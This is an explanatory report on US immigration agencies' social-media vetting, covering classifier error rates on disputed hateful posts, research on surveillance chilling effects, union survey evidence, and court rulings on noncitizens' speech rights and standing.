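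Annotators often disagree about which posts are hateful. In one part of the 2026 Twitter audit, at least one of three trained native speakers labelled 423 tweets as hateful, but all three agreed on only 103 of them. Requiring one vote instead of three therefore produces about four times as many hateful tweets. The base rate used in the calculation also depends on who decides what counts as hateful.

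The models erred more often on the same disputed posts. In the Arabic test, GPT-5.6 Terra and the smaller trained models were wrong on 30 to 45 percent of the comments on which annotators disagreed, but on only 9 to 23 percent when the annotators were unanimous. A model was counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. By that standard, one in three annotators is wrong on a comment that splits them two to one, so the models did about as well on disputed comments as an annotator picked at random.

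A more capable model could learn to predict the annotators' majority label more reliably, but it would be reproducing the views of three particular people. Two of the Moroccan annotators labelled just over half of the comments sexist, while the third labelled 35 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the two stricter annotators on about 84 percent of comments and with the third on 73 percent, so its answers would have scored differently with a different panel.

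In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to consider posts in African American English racist, whereas the annotators' own race made no difference. Hiring a more diverse group of annotators might therefore not be enough to remove the bias against the dialect.

Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, gave eight open models a definition of antisemitism along with each post. With good instructions, one of them outperformed an older model that had learned from labelled examples. But the models differed notably in how they explained their decisions, even though they all had the same definition. An agency using this method could also screen for a different opinion just by rewriting the definition.

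Vaguer categories of speech are harder to detect. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025) reports a test of software on terrorist, extremist and centrist quotations. The software recognised 97 percent of the terrorist quotations but only 81 percent of the extremist ones, and catching all of the extremist ones would have produced many false positives. The USCIS policy on "anti-American" views covers much speech that is milder than the extremist or terrorist quotations.

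Software cannot yet reliably recognise disputed posts so that a person can review them. Bazaid and Zubiaga tried several methods, including training models on annotators' individual votes and asking GPT-5.6 Terra to predict how the annotators would split. The best method did only slightly better than a simple program that looked at which words a comment contained. An officer therefore cannot take a model's confidence as a sign that reasonable people would agree with it.

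### Missing figures from the agencies

No immigration agency appears to have published error rates for software that screens posts, and CBP began using its search tool before testing was complete. Cozen O'Connor's *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* notes that USCIS has also released no error data for a simpler program, which labels the documents applicants upload. Lawyers report that officers have asked for documents their clients had already sent, which is consistent with the program mislabelling them.

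Laboratory tests cannot show how often agencies' screening is wrong. Agencies look for different things from hate-speech researchers, and they may have better tools or more information about each person. An officer can compare a post with an interview and a travel history, which should prevent some mistakes. But the tests use posts that do belong to the account in question, written by people with no reason to hide anything. Applicants who know that officers will look can delete posts, so the real rate of missed cases could be higher.

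Based on the published tests, an agency that uses software to search for a rare category of people among millions should expect most flags to be wrong, unless its tool is far better than any of those tested. It should expect more mistakes in languages and dialects in which the tool hasn't been tested, and more about people who write satire, quote their opponents or discuss religion. It should not assume that a newer model will settle borderline cases.

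The software's error rate does not show how many people have lost a visa or a green card because of a mistaken flag, since officers may dismiss nearly all the mistaken flags or hardly any. An agency could estimate that number by having people check a random sample of cases, including some that the software did not flag. Applicants cannot do this themselves, because they may never learn which post the software flagged.

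## Does vetting make people speak less?

Unlike a false positive, which harms someone the software or an officer has singled out, a chilling effect can reach people nobody has ever checked. It is also harder to prove. Suppose that Ana, the Brazilian doctoral student, posted about politics every day in 2024 and hardly at all in 2026. She may be posting less because she expects an officer to read her account, or because she is busy with her thesis or tired of X. To show a chilling effect, researchers need evidence that people gave up lawful speech and did so because they feared vetting.

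The best evidence would compare what people posted before and after a vetting rule took effect with what similar people not covered by the rule posted over the same period. Experiments are nearly as good at showing cause, because researchers choose at random who hears about the surveillance, but they usually measure what people say they would do in a hypothetical situation. Testimony under cross-examination can establish why one person stopped speaking, though not how many others did. Surveys provide numbers, but these depend on who answers and how well people know their own motives. Mathematical models are the weakest evidence because they show only what follows from their assumptions, though they can help explain the other evidence.

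Most measurements of actual behaviour come from a different setting, the 2013 disclosure of American intelligence agencies' mass surveillance. The direct evidence on noncitizens comes mostly from people suing the government.

### Readers and searchers after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor. They revealed PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from large internet companies. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined whether people then avoided reading about terrorism on Wikipedia. He matched 48 English articles, such as those on dirty bombs and suicide attacks, to a DHS list of terrorism keywords. He then counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totalled 81 million.

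Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

monthly views = b₀ + b₁ × month + b₂ × (1 after June 2013, 0 before) + b₃ × months since June 2013

Here b₂ measures the sudden drop and b₃ the change in the trend. Monthly views fell immediately by about 995,000, or roughly a third. Two wars in Gaza had caused huge spikes in traffic to the article on Hamas, so Penney also ran the analysis without it. In that analysis, the immediate drop was just under 25 percent, and the trend changed from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000.

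Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell 15 percent that June, so the disclosures could account for only about 10 percentage points of the drop. Penney had no true control group, because the surveillance potentially affected everyone. He instead compared the 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concerns with 25 articles on domestic security agencies. Views of the terrorism articles fell about 26 percent, while views of the security agency articles did not change significantly.

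The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised the method but noted that Penney had counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain some of the long decline, especially since his total for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms. But it doesn't explain a sudden drop in a single month well, and it should have affected the articles on security agencies too. The immediate effect therefore looks real, but the evidence that it lasted is much weaker because it depends on Penney leaving out the Hamas article.

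In an earlier, similar study of Google searches, the economist Catherine Tucker and her co-author Alex Marthews used the same DHS list and asked people to rate how sensitive its terms were. Searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5 percent after the disclosures, according to Penney. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, noted that this small fall occurred only in the United States, while searches in general kept growing. It called a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". In a note included in Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014), Tucker mentions, as one reason to expect no effect, that the revelations might have interested few people.

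Other data suggest that most people did not stay worried for long. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* tracked American web users from May 2013 to January 2014 through Bing searches, page visits and the use of privacy tools. Use of Tor, which conceals a person's location and browsing, rose by up to 10 percent for a few weeks but showed no sustained growth. On the day of the disclosures, searches on the NSA, surveillance and the government rose by at most 0.08 percentage points. By comparison, the birth of Prince George that July raised searches for the royal baby by 1.5 points. These findings make a permanent change in reading habits less likely, though they do not directly contradict Penney, since a person can avoid an article on dirty bombs without installing a privacy tool.

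All this research concerned reading and searching. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a media researcher at Wayne State University, ran an experiment on how surveillance affects speaking among people who believe they are in the minority (Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*). In January 2015, she randomly chose 121 of 255 American adults and reminded them that the NSA monitors citizens' online activities. All 255 then looked at an invented Facebook post about US air strikes on Islamic State and rated how likely they were to comment on it, share it, like it or write their own.

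The reminder had no overall effect on people's willingness to speak. An effect appeared only when Stoycheff also considered whether participants thought the surveillance was justified. Fisher (2016) reported in the magazine *Reason* that people who believed they had "nothing to hide" were the most reluctant to express minority opinions. This result is fragile because it depends on a combination of three factors in a small sample, and Stoycheff could assign only the reminder at random. People who approve of surveillance may differ from others in ways she did not measure.

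By contrast, an older survey by the political scientist Krueger found that in 2003, people with minority opinions who thought the government was monitoring them were more active in online politics. Stoycheff's explanation is that activists may be more likely to suspect surveillance in the first place. The same problem affects any survey of noncitizens, because those who post the most about politics have the most reason to follow news about vetting.

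The people in these studies had little to lose, since Americans did not risk deportation by reading about dirty bombs. Visa applicants have much more at stake, so vetting could well have a larger effect on them, but nobody can calculate its size from a fall in Wikipedia traffic.

### Legal risk and social pressure

Lawyers usually explain chilling effects with the account that the legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave in 1978, in which people avoid lawful speech because they fear that the law will punish them anyway. On this view, a visa holder considers how likely she is to lose her visa over a post and how much that would hurt, and deletes the post if the risk is too high.

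Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that this account is too narrow and has little empirical support. He thinks people mostly respond to what they perceive as the social norm. When they are unsure what is permitted and who is watching, they look for signs of what is acceptable and act accordingly. On his view, a chilling effect includes what people say as well as what they leave out. Ana might stop criticising the president and also start posting pictures of baseball games. *The Conforming Effect*, a law article that draws on social psychology, goes further, arguing that people under surveillance conform to a group's norms without noticing it.

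Penney's own Wikipedia research offers some support for this. He asked 415 people to rate the 48 topics on a scale from 1 to 5. They were not very worried about getting into trouble for reading about the topics, but they gave a higher rating to how likely they would be to avoid them if they knew the government was monitoring people. That rating averaged 2.62, which is still below the middle of the scale, but people who avoid a topic without much fear of trouble must have some other reason.

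Levy (2022), in *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, found Penney's argument persuasive. But for noncitizens, the older theory also explains a great deal, because the penalties are real and officials have publicised them. The two theories differ most in the remedy they imply. If Ana fears only legal punishment, USCIS could reassure her by publishing a precise list of what counts as "anti-American" and keeping to it. If Penney is right, she will also notice that her friends have stopped posting, and the list may not be enough to make her start again.

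### Three professors and 1,904 union members

The strongest direct evidence comes from the trial in *AAUP v. Rubio*, a case academics brought against the deportation of pro-Palestinian students and scholars. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's appeal brief, Nadje Al-Ali, a Brown University professor with a green card, testified that she stopped signing open letters and helping students negotiate with the university over their protests. She said she also dropped research she had begun for an article on Hamas and Israel, changed her travel plans and turned down a public leadership role. Two philosophers, Megan Hyska and Bernhard Nickel, described giving up public writing, open letters and protests.

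Young, the trial judge, believed the three professors. They testified under oath, government lawyers could question them, and each could point to work they had been doing shortly before they stopped. Their testimony is good evidence that the arrests silenced particular people, but three professors who were willing to appear in court cannot show how common this was. They may have been unusually worried, but also unusually brave, since a more frightened person would not have testified.

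Their associations provided some wider evidence. Many noncitizens left the AAUP, and others stopped attending its online meetings or turned off their cameras. The Middle East Studies Association, which has over 2,000 members, estimated that its year-end membership would be about 10 percent below expectations. Budget cuts or a high conference fee could also reduce membership, so that figure is weaker evidence than the testimony.

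The three unions suing over social media surveillance (the United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers) surveyed their members. The surveys in UAW's complaint excluded respondents who did not already know about the monitoring. The last column below covers everyone who did not report being a noncitizen, calculated by subtracting the noncitizens from the totals.

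| Union | Respondents who knew of the monitoring | Noncitizens who changed their social media activity | Others who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | 770 | 217 of 257 (84%) | 254 of 513 (50%) |
| CWA | 126 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 37 of 117 (32%) |
| AFT | 1,008 | 43 of 54 (80%) | 289 of 954 (30%) |

Of the 770 UAW members, 384 had held back at least one post, 178 had removed posts and 122 had deleted entire accounts. Nearly all the noncitizens who made changes said they feared the administration would scrutinise or target them personally.

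These percentages almost certainly exaggerate how common the effect is. Over 1,000 people answered the UAW's survey, a small fraction of its membership, and members who had deleted posts had more reason to answer than those who had not. The figures also exclude respondents who had never heard of the monitoring. Including them lowers the share of AFT respondents who changed their behaviour from 33 percent to 20 percent.

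The surveys' wording was also leading. They called the subject "Viewpoint-Driven Monitoring of Non-Citizens' Social Media", which treats the unions' main allegation as a fact, and asked whether people had changed their activity as a result. A neutral survey would have first asked whether people were posting less, and then asked why.

Selection cannot explain the whole result, because even if every member who did not respond had kept posting as before, 264 noncitizens would still have reported a change. The surveys are reasonable evidence that the effect exists among hundreds of people, but poor evidence of the share of all noncitizens it has reached. A survey of a random sample of international students, with questions about posting placed before any mention of the government, would give a much better estimate of that share.

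In the UAW survey, 20 of 23 permanent residents had changed their activity, about the same share as among student and exchange visa holders. The AFT figure for permanent residents was 22 of 30. This fits Penney's theory, because permanent residents have more legal protection than students on visas and should have been noticeably less cautious if they were carefully weighing legal risk. But the numbers are small, and permanent residents had seen ICE arrest Mahmoud Khalil, also a permanent resident, so they may have judged their risk sensibly.

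The unions also describe individual members, who are anonymous and have not been cross-examined. One student removed everything about Palestine or gender identity from social media before a trip abroad in March 2025 and later cut online activity by about 75 percent. A teacher with a green card dropped Palestine from the usual curriculum, fearing that a lecture might be posted online.

Others avoided contact with the immigration system. Two students with expired entry visas stayed in the United States because they feared that a consulate would refuse them new ones, and one of them missed professional opportunities as a result. Another put off applying for a green card. Refusal statistics do not include people who hold off applying. The unions surveyed only people who were already in the country, so their results also do not show how many foreigners chose a university or conference in another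 country instead.

The UAW and the AFT both report that the monitoring had the opposite effect on some members, especially US citizens, who became more active in the union. This may offset part of the overall loss of speech, but it does little for a student who has deleted her account. The extra speech also comes from people with less to fear, so public debate still loses noncitizens' experience.

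### What software adds to the fear

An applicant with a few hundred followers could once assume that no officer would bother to read her posts. Software makes it believable that the government could search everyone's. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, provide a model of how this affects speech. Each person wants to express a certain amount of dissent, from 0 to 1, and the authority tolerates dissent up to some limit. People who want to exceed the limit must choose between speaking out and holding back. When every violation carries the same penalty, a person speaks out only if

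boldness × (desired dissent − tolerated dissent) > severity × chance of detection

The chance of detection is s + (1 − s) × d, where s is the level of surveillance and d is the strength of the dissent. Strong dissent attracts attention even when s is zero, but as surveillance increases, the authority is more likely to notice mild dissent too. Losing a visa resembles a fixed penalty, because a visa cannot be partly revoked.

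Suppose Ana's desired dissent is 0.5, the tolerated level is 0.2 and her boldness is 1, so speaking freely is worth 0.3 to her. The severity of the penalty is 0.5. With surveillance at 0.1, the chance of detection is 0.55 and the expected penalty is 0.275, which is less than 0.3, so she posts what she thinks. If surveillance rises to 0.6 while the tolerated level and the penalty's severity stay the same, the chance of detection becomes 0.8 and the expected penalty 0.4. This is more than 0.3, so she limits herself to what the authority tolerates, even though nobody has punished her.

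If the severity had been 5, which might represent detention and deportation, she would have held back at either level of surveillance. Automation therefore makes the most difference when the penalty is moderate, such as a delayed application or a refused ESTA. Someone who expects to lose her home and career may hold back just because a hostile stranger could report her.

Daymude and colleagues show that these results also hold when people have only a rough estimate of the rules and the surveillance. Ana responds to what she believes, so an official who tells a reporter that AI is reading students' accounts can silence her even if the program does not exist. One UAW member, a student, learned of the monitoring and the supposed use of AI from the news, then deleted posts about Palestine from a private Twitter account that did not carry the student's real name.

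In the model, an authority can always silence everyone by tolerating nothing, observing everything and threatening a penalty so severe that nobody risks it. It then never has to carry out the threat. A very intimidating programme should therefore produce few denials, as should a harmless one. This bears on the government's argument that the unions have not identified a single benefit USCIS denied because of social media vetting.

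Few governments could introduce such a policy overnight, so Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that starts moderate and changes its policy in small steps. In one run with 100,000 people, it first relaxed its rules because punishing so many would have been too great a burden. It then gradually lowered its tolerance while raising surveillance and penalties, and people with strong views held back a little more at each step to stay within the limit. Whether an authority succeeds, and how quickly, depends heavily on how many people are willing to accept punishment early on.

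In the model, surveillance is free for the authority and only punishment has a cost. That is unrealistic when analysts do all the reading, but becomes more realistic as software that can do it gets cheaper. Other assumptions fit vetting less well. People in the model do not influence one another, which leaves out the social pressure that Penney considers central. The authority also punishes every violation it sees, which the US government plainly does not.

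Some real-world evidence fits the model. Daymude and colleagues cite a study of Twitter users in Hong Kong, who deleted or restricted accounts, removed old posts and moved away from sensitive topics after a new national security law. They also cite a 2017 survey by Penney in which personal legal threats and certain government surveillance led to more self-censorship than a statute did. The Hong Kong study comes closest to the ideal evidence because it examined accounts instead of asking people about them. However, users there faced criminal penalties, and the law changed much more than just the level of surveillance.

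In the model, Ana has at least some idea where the limit is. In practice, applicants don't know what a classifier flags or how an officer will interpret the result. One response is to stay well below any plausible limit. A green card holder in the CWA explained that "even something small could get you in trouble", and deleted an entire X account because there were too many old posts to check. Software makes this worse because it can search old posts far faster than their author can reread them. A cautious person may also remove a like or stop following a news source. In the UAW survey, 169 people had unfollowed accounts or groups.

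Vetting affects citizens because their accounts are connected to those of noncitizens. In the UAW survey, 453 people had changed their activity out of fear for themselves or people they knew, and 275 of them were worried about international students in their lives. In the AFT survey, the figures were 122 out of 270. A program that maps contacts would give them reason to worry, though a person could find the same connections by reading a list of tagged friends. Vetting also affects readers. Of the 223 people who answered the CWA survey, 48 said that accounts they relied on for information had stopped or reduced political posts.

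None of this evidence isolates the effect of automation. The unions asked about government monitoring in general, without mentioning software, so their surveys cannot show whether people fear software more than an officer. A researcher could test this with an experiment like Stoycheff's, telling some visa holders that an officer may look at their accounts, others that software will search all of them, and a third group nothing.

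### Arrests, publicity and vetting

Even if noncitizens are speaking less, vetting may not be the reason. In March 2025 a security camera filmed agents seizing Rümeysa Öztürk. Officials promised more arrests, and Canary Mission published the names of protesters. Any of these could make a student delete her posts, even if consular officers never looked at social media.

The members' statements partly support this view. Several mention the detention of Khalil or Öztürk, and one member made an X profile private because of the president's executive orders. Al-Ali and the other professors were responding to a policy of arrest and deportation, so their testimony is much better evidence about the effect of "Catch and Revoke" than about the effect of asking for account names on a visa form.

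Any chilling effect also depends on publicity, since people can't fear a programme they have never heard of. The government publicised both the arrests and the vetting, and the two reinforce each other because the arrests show what can happen and the vetting makes it seem that it could happen to anyone. But the right remedy depends on which of them causes more of the silence. If it is mostly the arrests, removing a question from an application form would change little. If people mainly fear their next visa application, those who have one coming up should be the most cautious.

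Some union members connect their silence to a specific application. One student planned to review old posts before applying to USCIS for permission to work after graduation. Another had avoided renewing a visa because the form asks for social media handles. These are signs that the vetting itself has an effect, though the unions chose which members to describe.

In the three surveys, 36 members had made a private account public, which the arrests alone would not explain. Most did so because they feared adverse government action if they kept it private. But 35 of the 36 had also limited what others could see or find out about them online. An officer who looks at such a profile learns less about the applicant, so the chilling effect also undermines the vetting.

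The timing of the State Department's rollout happens to allow a better test. The department extended the online presence review to H-1B workers in December 2025, but to Canadian and Mexican professionals on TN visas only in October 2026. Between those dates, both groups saw the same arrests and read the same news. If H-1B workers with renewals due began to post less than similar TN workers during those months, publicity about the arrests could not easily explain the difference.

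The comparison could mislead because the department also told H-1B applicants to make their profiles public. A researcher who counted only public posts might find more of them even while people were writing fewer. Counting private posts would require users' consent, and the most frightened users would probably refuse. The researcher would also have to protect a collection of noncitizens' political opinions that the government might want to see.

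### Speech the government may want to deter

Vetting should deter some speech, such as threats and recruitment for armed groups. The law also treats noncitizens' speech more strictly than citizens'. As the Knight First Amendment Institute explains in its brief, a noncitizen who endorses or espouses terrorist activity can be inadmissible and deportable. Congress evidently wanted to discourage such statements, so a drop in them would not by itself show that vetting has gone too far.

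However, the reported changes mostly concern other speech. Of the 471 UAW members who changed their activity, 416 had cut back on criticism of the Trump administration or its policies, and 394 on support for Palestinians or criticism of the Israeli government. One member stopped promoting fundraisers for Doctors Without Borders and the Red Cross. Others declined to appear as co-authors of a union paper or to vote in a union election.

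The surveys were not designed to detect a reduction in unlawful speech, and few people would tell their union that they had deleted a threat. Some posts that respondents described as support for Palestinians may have praised Hamas. But the government would need to show that vetting reduces dangerous speech enough to justify also suppressing lawful speech, and it has published no evidence that it does.

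## What a person can contest in court

Whether a US court will consider the harm vetting does to speech depends first on where the speaker is. A visa applicant abroad has almost no way to challenge a refusal. A foreign student already in the US has constitutional rights, but Congress has removed many of the ways to enforce them. Associations have recently had more success than individuals because they can challenge a policy without asking a judge to review anyone's visa.

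### Applicants abroad

Under the doctrine of consular nonreviewability, federal courts do not review a consular officer's refusal of a visa. If the refusal burdens an American's own rights, that person can sometimes get a limited review under the standard set in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). In that case, American universities had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak. The law barred advocates of communism, and officials refused to waive the bar because he had strayed from his stated plans on an earlier trip. Professors sued because they wanted to hear him. The Supreme Court acknowledged their First Amendment interest but accepted the officials' reason as "facially legitimate and bona fide".

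*Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024) made visa refusals even harder to contest. A consular officer had refused a visa to the Salvadoran husband of Sandra Muñoz, an American citizen, citing only a provision about people expected to engage in unlawful activity. About three years later, during her lawsuit, the State Department disclosed that officials believed he belonged to the gang MS-13, partly because of his tattoos. The couple denied it and said officials had misread the tattoos. The Supreme Court held that a citizen has no fundamental right to have a foreign spouse admitted, so Muñoz could not use her marriage to obtain a review. A refusal based on a misread social media post would be just as hard to challenge.

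The government's best argument for the doctrine is that Congress and the president decide who may enter, often using confidential information. A judge who weighed an applicant's speech against foreign policy would in effect be deciding who gets a visa. Challengers can reply that *Mandel* still requires a legitimate reason and that the Supreme Court left open what happens when officials give none. They can also argue that the doctrine protects decisions about individuals, not a general instruction to refuse people for their opinions.

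It is less clear whether foreigners who live in the United States keep their First Amendment rights while traveling abroad. In the lawsuit over account names on visa forms, a Washington judge held that foreigners outside the country have no First Amendment rights. But the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled in 2012 that Rahinah Ibrahim could bring First Amendment claims. She was a Stanford student whose visa the government had revoked while she was abroad. Whether Ana keeps her rights while visiting her family in Brazil may depend on which court hears her case.

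### Residents facing deportation

In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), the Supreme Court wrote that noncitizens living in the country have freedom of speech. The government had tried to deport Harry Bridges, an Australian-born dockworkers' leader, for affiliation with the Communist Party. The Court blocked the deportation on narrower grounds, finding that officials had read "affiliation" too broadly and had relied on unsworn statements that their own rules excluded. In *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), the Court let the government deport three long-term residents who had once belonged to the Communist Party.

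On the government's best reading, *Harisiades* shows that residents can be deported over political associations. The government also argues that noncitizens' rights follow an "ascending scale", so a student on a temporary visa has less protection than a citizen. *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (*AADC*, 1999) also supports the government's position. Eight supporters of a Palestinian group, six of them accused of routine visa violations, argued that officials had singled them out for their politics. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred their suit. It added that a person unlawfully in the country generally cannot use selective enforcement as a defence against deportation. If the State Department revoked Ana's visa, the government might argue that she was now in the country unlawfully and that this rule covered her, even though its own decision had put her in that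 position.

Challengers argue that *Harisiades* applied the same test the Court then used for citizens. Under that test, the Court had upheld the convictions of American Communist leaders a year earlier. Since 1969 it has protected even advocacy of violence, unless the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. If the challengers are right, noncitizens' protection grew along with everyone else's. Their reading is the more convincing one, but the Supreme Court has not confirmed it.

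In *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the plaintiffs, Stanford's student newspaper and an anonymous student on a visa. On 28 August, Judge Noël Wise held that the First Amendment protects lawfully present noncitizens from deportation for speech as fully as it protects citizens from punishment for speech. She noted that the government had cited no case applying its "ascending scale" to the speech of lawfully present noncitizens.

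The judge declared it unconstitutional for officials to use two powers against protected speech. One lets the Secretary of State override the safeguard for lawful speech in deportation cases, and the other is the discretion to revoke visas. At trial, the government's lawyer suggested that commenting on a peace deal under negotiation abroad might justify enforcement. The newspaper's lawyer said a student could then be deported for an editorial criticising a deal with Iran, and the government did not deny it.

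The government's defence made the case easier for the plaintiffs to win. The government conceded that the deportation power depends on the content and viewpoint of speech, which normally triggers strict scrutiny. That test requires officials to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government argued almost entirely for a different test and barely tried to meet this one. Wise also had to follow Ninth Circuit precedent that treats noncitizens' speech rights as fully applicable in deportation cases. A court outside the Ninth Circuit could reach a different result if the government argued its case better.

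### A wrong account in Ana's file

Suppose software mistakenly links Ana to a stranger's X account that praises an armed group. Her options depend on which agency acts on the mistake.

If a consulate refuses Ana a visa, she may never learn about the social media account matched to her. Officers normally have to name the legal provision behind a finding of inadmissibility, but the statute exempts them when the ground is crime or security. They can also refuse a student who has not shown that she will go home after her studies, and a standard letter on that ground need not mention a post. Visa records are confidential by law, and Ana has no right to see the post or any score. She can apply again, but she can hardly correct a match she does not know about.

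Ana is in a better position at USCIS, whose regulations generally require officers to tell her about damaging information before they deny her application. She could then show that the account belongs to someone else. The regulations have exceptions for classified information, and they do not expressly require officers to disclose a score or explain how software found the post.

If USCIS refuses her green card anyway, a court may be unable to correct the mistake. Who owns an X account is a question of fact, and in *Patel v. Garland* (2022) the Supreme Court held that judges cannot review factual findings behind certain discretionary refusals, including green card refusals. That case arose from a deportation proceeding, but lower courts have generally applied the same bar to refusals by USCIS.

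Visa holders get the least warning when a visa is revoked. The statute requires the State Department to notify the Attorney General but does not mention the visa holder. A regulation requires consular officers to notify the holder if practicable, unless the department instructs otherwise. The department chose a "silent" revocation for Rümeysa Öztürk, who learned of it only after agents had seized her.

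Once ICE starts a deportation case, Ana can see the evidence against her, question witnesses and hire a lawyer at her own expense. The government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that she is deportable. But if the charge is that she no longer has a valid visa, the main fact to prove is the revocation, and the account may never come up. Under the foreign-policy ground, immigration courts have treated a letter from the Secretary of State as sufficient proof. Several provisions of title 8 of the US Code limit what other courts can do.

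| Provision | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| § 1201(i) | Court review of a visa revocation | Review in a deportation case, if the revocation is the only ground for removal |
| § 1252(a)(2)(B) | Review of many discretionary refusals | Legal and constitutional questions, on appeal from a removal order |
| § 1252(g) | A noncitizen's challenge to the government's decision to start a deportation case, decide it or carry out a removal | Claims about other decisions |
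| § 1252(a)(5) and (b)(9) | Legal and factual questions arising from a removal, until there is a final order | A petition to an appeals court after that order |
| § 1252(f)(1) | Lower courts' injunctions against the operation of the removal laws | Orders protecting an individual already in proceedings |

These limits affect even someone who eventually wins. The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling against Mahmoud Khalil requires people in removal proceedings to wait until that final appeal to raise legal questions, even if they say the harm in the meantime cannot be undone. Ana could spend months in detention before a federal judge considered whether the government had punished her for speaking.

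She can also ask for her records. Anyone can file a freedom of information request, though agencies can withhold law enforcement material. The Privacy Act gives citizens and permanent residents, but generally not students on visas, a right to seek corrections. DHS has also exempted many of its systems.

### When fear counts as an injury

A person who stops posting before the government acts against her may have trouble establishing standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued over the Army's surveillance of civilians, which they said discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four, holding that a "subjective chill" from the mere existence of surveillance was not enough. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court added that people cannot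 create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they only suspect.

Both rulings help the government in vetting cases, because an official who reads a public post does not usually cause a legal injury. But the *Laird* plaintiffs did not show that the Army had any power to punish them. Immigration agencies can refuse a green card or deport someone, so a student who fears vetting may fear those penalties as well as being watched.

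Plaintiffs can overcome *Laird* most directly by showing a credible threat. The anonymous student in the Stanford case had belonged to Students for Justice in Palestine, accused Israel of genocide online, and appeared on Canary Mission's list. She had stopped protesting and deactivated her main social media account. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared her with Khalil, Öztürk and Mohsen Mahdawi, and found her fear well founded. Under a Ninth Circuit ruling from earlier in 2026, self-censorship based on such a fear counts as an injury.

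The government replied that it had taken far fewer enforcement actions over the past year, particularly against people who said similar things. Wise answered that noncitizen students had gone quiet because the threats had worked. This explanation is plausible and fits Daymude and colleagues' model of self-censorship, but it is hard to disprove. If both arrests and their absence support standing, the government needs another way to show that a threat has ended, such as a clear public promise not to act on protected speech, which it did not make in this case.

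Associations can also show how they are harmed when their members stay silent. Noncitizens had left the Stanford newspaper, refused assignments and asked it to take down articles. International students had largely stopped speaking to its reporters. The government formally agreed to these facts, so the plaintiffs did not have to rely on a survey.

The court also agreed that noncitizen contributors would start writing again if they no longer saw a threat of revocation or deportation. That helped establish that a ruling could remedy the injury, the point on which *Doc Society v. Rubio* had failed. The three unions suing over social media surveillance have also passed the first test of standing.

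### *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*

The fullest ruling on how an association can challenge immigration policy came from a dispute over content moderation, meaning platforms' decisions about which posts to remove, label or show to fewer people. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR) has about 500 members, including researchers, fact checkers and advocates, in 47 countries. It formed in 2022 after Meta, Facebook's parent company, demanded that two New York University researchers abandon a study of disinformation.

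Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the policy on 28 May 2025. An internal memo let the State Department restrict visas for foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in," censorship of protected expression in the United States, and for their immediate families. Most of its examples were uses of state power, such as threatening to arrest people over posts on American platforms or fining those platforms. In July the department revoked the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, several of his colleagues, and family members.

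According to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the State Department sent a cable in December instructing consular officers to "thoroughly explore" the work histories, résumés, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances of H-1B applicants. Officers were to look for work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or "trust and safety", the industry's term for protecting users from abuse. If they found any, they were to pursue a finding that the applicant was ineligible. The department never released the cable, but the government acknowledged it after the press reported on it.

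Nothing in the ruling shows that software did this searching. But the search would be easy to automate, since a program can find "content moderation" in a LinkedIn profile far more reliably than it can detect hostility to America. The program would also find people whose jobs had nothing to do with suppressing speech. If Ana had spent a year removing fraudulent advertisements for a Brazilian platform, the cable's list would probably cover her.

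On 23 December Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States, saying that they had led efforts to make American platforms suppress opinions. They included Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate and was a permanent resident. Rubio had declared Ahmed deportable four days earlier without warning him. Another court temporarily blocked Ahmed's detention. His organisation belonged to CITR, as did another whose leader was among the five.

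CITR sued on 9 March 2026. It argued that the policy discriminated by viewpoint, was too vague and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, and asked the court to halt it while the case continued. The government replied that no unified policy existed, only a visa restriction and separate decisions about individuals. It said it was acting against foreign censorship rather than research, and that someone with no link to a foreign government had "nothing to fear" for advocating content moderation. It also relied on *Mandel* and *Muñoz*. In May the government asked the judge to dismiss the suit for lack of injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026).

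Chief Judge James Boasberg ruled for CITR on 14 July. He treated the memo, the cable and the December actions as one policy because officials had described them that way. Rubio had based his decision about Ahmed on the "same foreign policy objectives" as the May announcement, and a senior official had told Congress that Ahmed was a target of the policy.

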